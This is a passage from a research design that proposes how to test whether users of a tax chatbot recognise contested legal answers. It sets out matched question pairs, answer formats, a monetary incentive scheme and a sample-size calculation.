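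Schneiders and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they tested whether people could recognize AI-written advice, since a participant who suspects AI everywhere will label every AI text correctly without being able to tell the difference. They asked for ratings on a six-point scale, from "definitely AI" to "definitely a lawyer", and used a signal detection method that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. Ratings from "definitely settled" to "definitely contested" would allow the same analysis here, and would record more of what participants know than yes-or-no answers do.

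### An adequate trial

A good trial would start with matched pairs of questions. One pair might ask when rewards from a user's own staking equipment become income, which is contested, and whether a gain on selling the coins is taxable, which is settled. The two answers should be similar in length, difficulty and the amount of money involved, or participants may react to those differences instead. Some of the settled answers should be surprising, because participants may otherwise assume that any surprising answer is contested. Several tax lawyers, including some from each side of the staking argument, would have to confirm which questions remain contested when everyone has the same facts and current sources.

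Even careful matching leaves differences, so some pairs could use an invented state. In one version, the state's highest court has decided the point. In the other version, two lower courts have disagreed about it. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in what users say must come from the report of the dispute. These pairs are less realistic, so the trial needs both kinds.

The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of several formats: a single reading stated as fact, the same answer with a general warning that AI can make mistakes, an answer that begins "I'm not sure, but", an answer that says experts disagree, and one that also explains why they disagree, which side is stronger and what the consequences are. The general warning and the "I'm not sure, but" opening would also appear on settled answers, because products use them that way. Because length alone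 raises confidence, the researchers should add a single-reading answer padded to the length of the fullest one.

The comprehension test should ask why the answer might turn out to be wrong, with these options:

- experts who know the facts disagree about the rule
- the chatbot may have made a mistake
- the answer depends on a fact the user didn't give
- the law may have changed since the chatbot's sources appeared
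- there is no serious doubt

A few questions with a missing fact or an old source would show whether users choose those reasons when they apply. Existing designs come close. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checking factual claims could use an AI's verdict or do more research. Those who wanted more research chose a reason: the AI was wrong, more information was needed, or "other". Someone who thought experts disagreed would have had to choose "other".

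Participants who pick the right reason should then identify the point on which the two sides disagree, as the students in *Reasoning Consensus* did, and estimate the chance that each side would win in court. A follow-up a week later would test recall. The decision should come before the comprehension questions, and most of those questions should wait until participants have made all their decisions, because anyone who has just answered five questions about expert disagreement will look for it in the next answer.

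Participants' decisions can show whether they understand that an answer is contested only if they lose money by being too careful as well as by being too trusting. Suppose each question carries a $10 bonus, and the researchers pay out one question at random. A participant who relies on the reading the chatbot favors loses $8 if that reading fails. Participants can buy protection against this loss for $2, which stands in for a lawyer's fee. The reading never fails on settled questions, but on contested ones a random draw makes it fail as often as the panel of lawyers expects, say 35% of the time. Going without protection on a contested question then costs an average of 0.35 × $8, or $2.80, so paying $2 for protection is worthwhile on contested questions and a waste of money on settled ones.

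If half the questions are contested, someone who always buys protection loses an average of $2.00 per question. Someone who never buys it loses $1.40, and someone who buys it only for contested questions loses $1.00. A format that merely frightens people would push them towards always buying protection, which is worse than ignoring every warning.

The number of participants needed depends on how much their *D* scores vary. If the standard deviation is 30 points, about 140 people per format would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two formats. Seven groups, including the padded version and the control group that sees no answers, would need about 1,000 people, and more if the researchers want to compare every pair of formats. They should also draw the questions from a large pool, because a result from six tax questions may reflect those six more than contested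 answers in general.

A bonus of a few dollars puts less at stake than a real tax bill, so the last step would be a field trial with people who bring their own questions to a tax chatbot. After the filing deadline, researchers would survey them on whether they disclosed a position, kept records for a refund claim or paid for advice. It would be unethical to give some of them an answer that hides a dispute, so the trial should compare only formats that report it.
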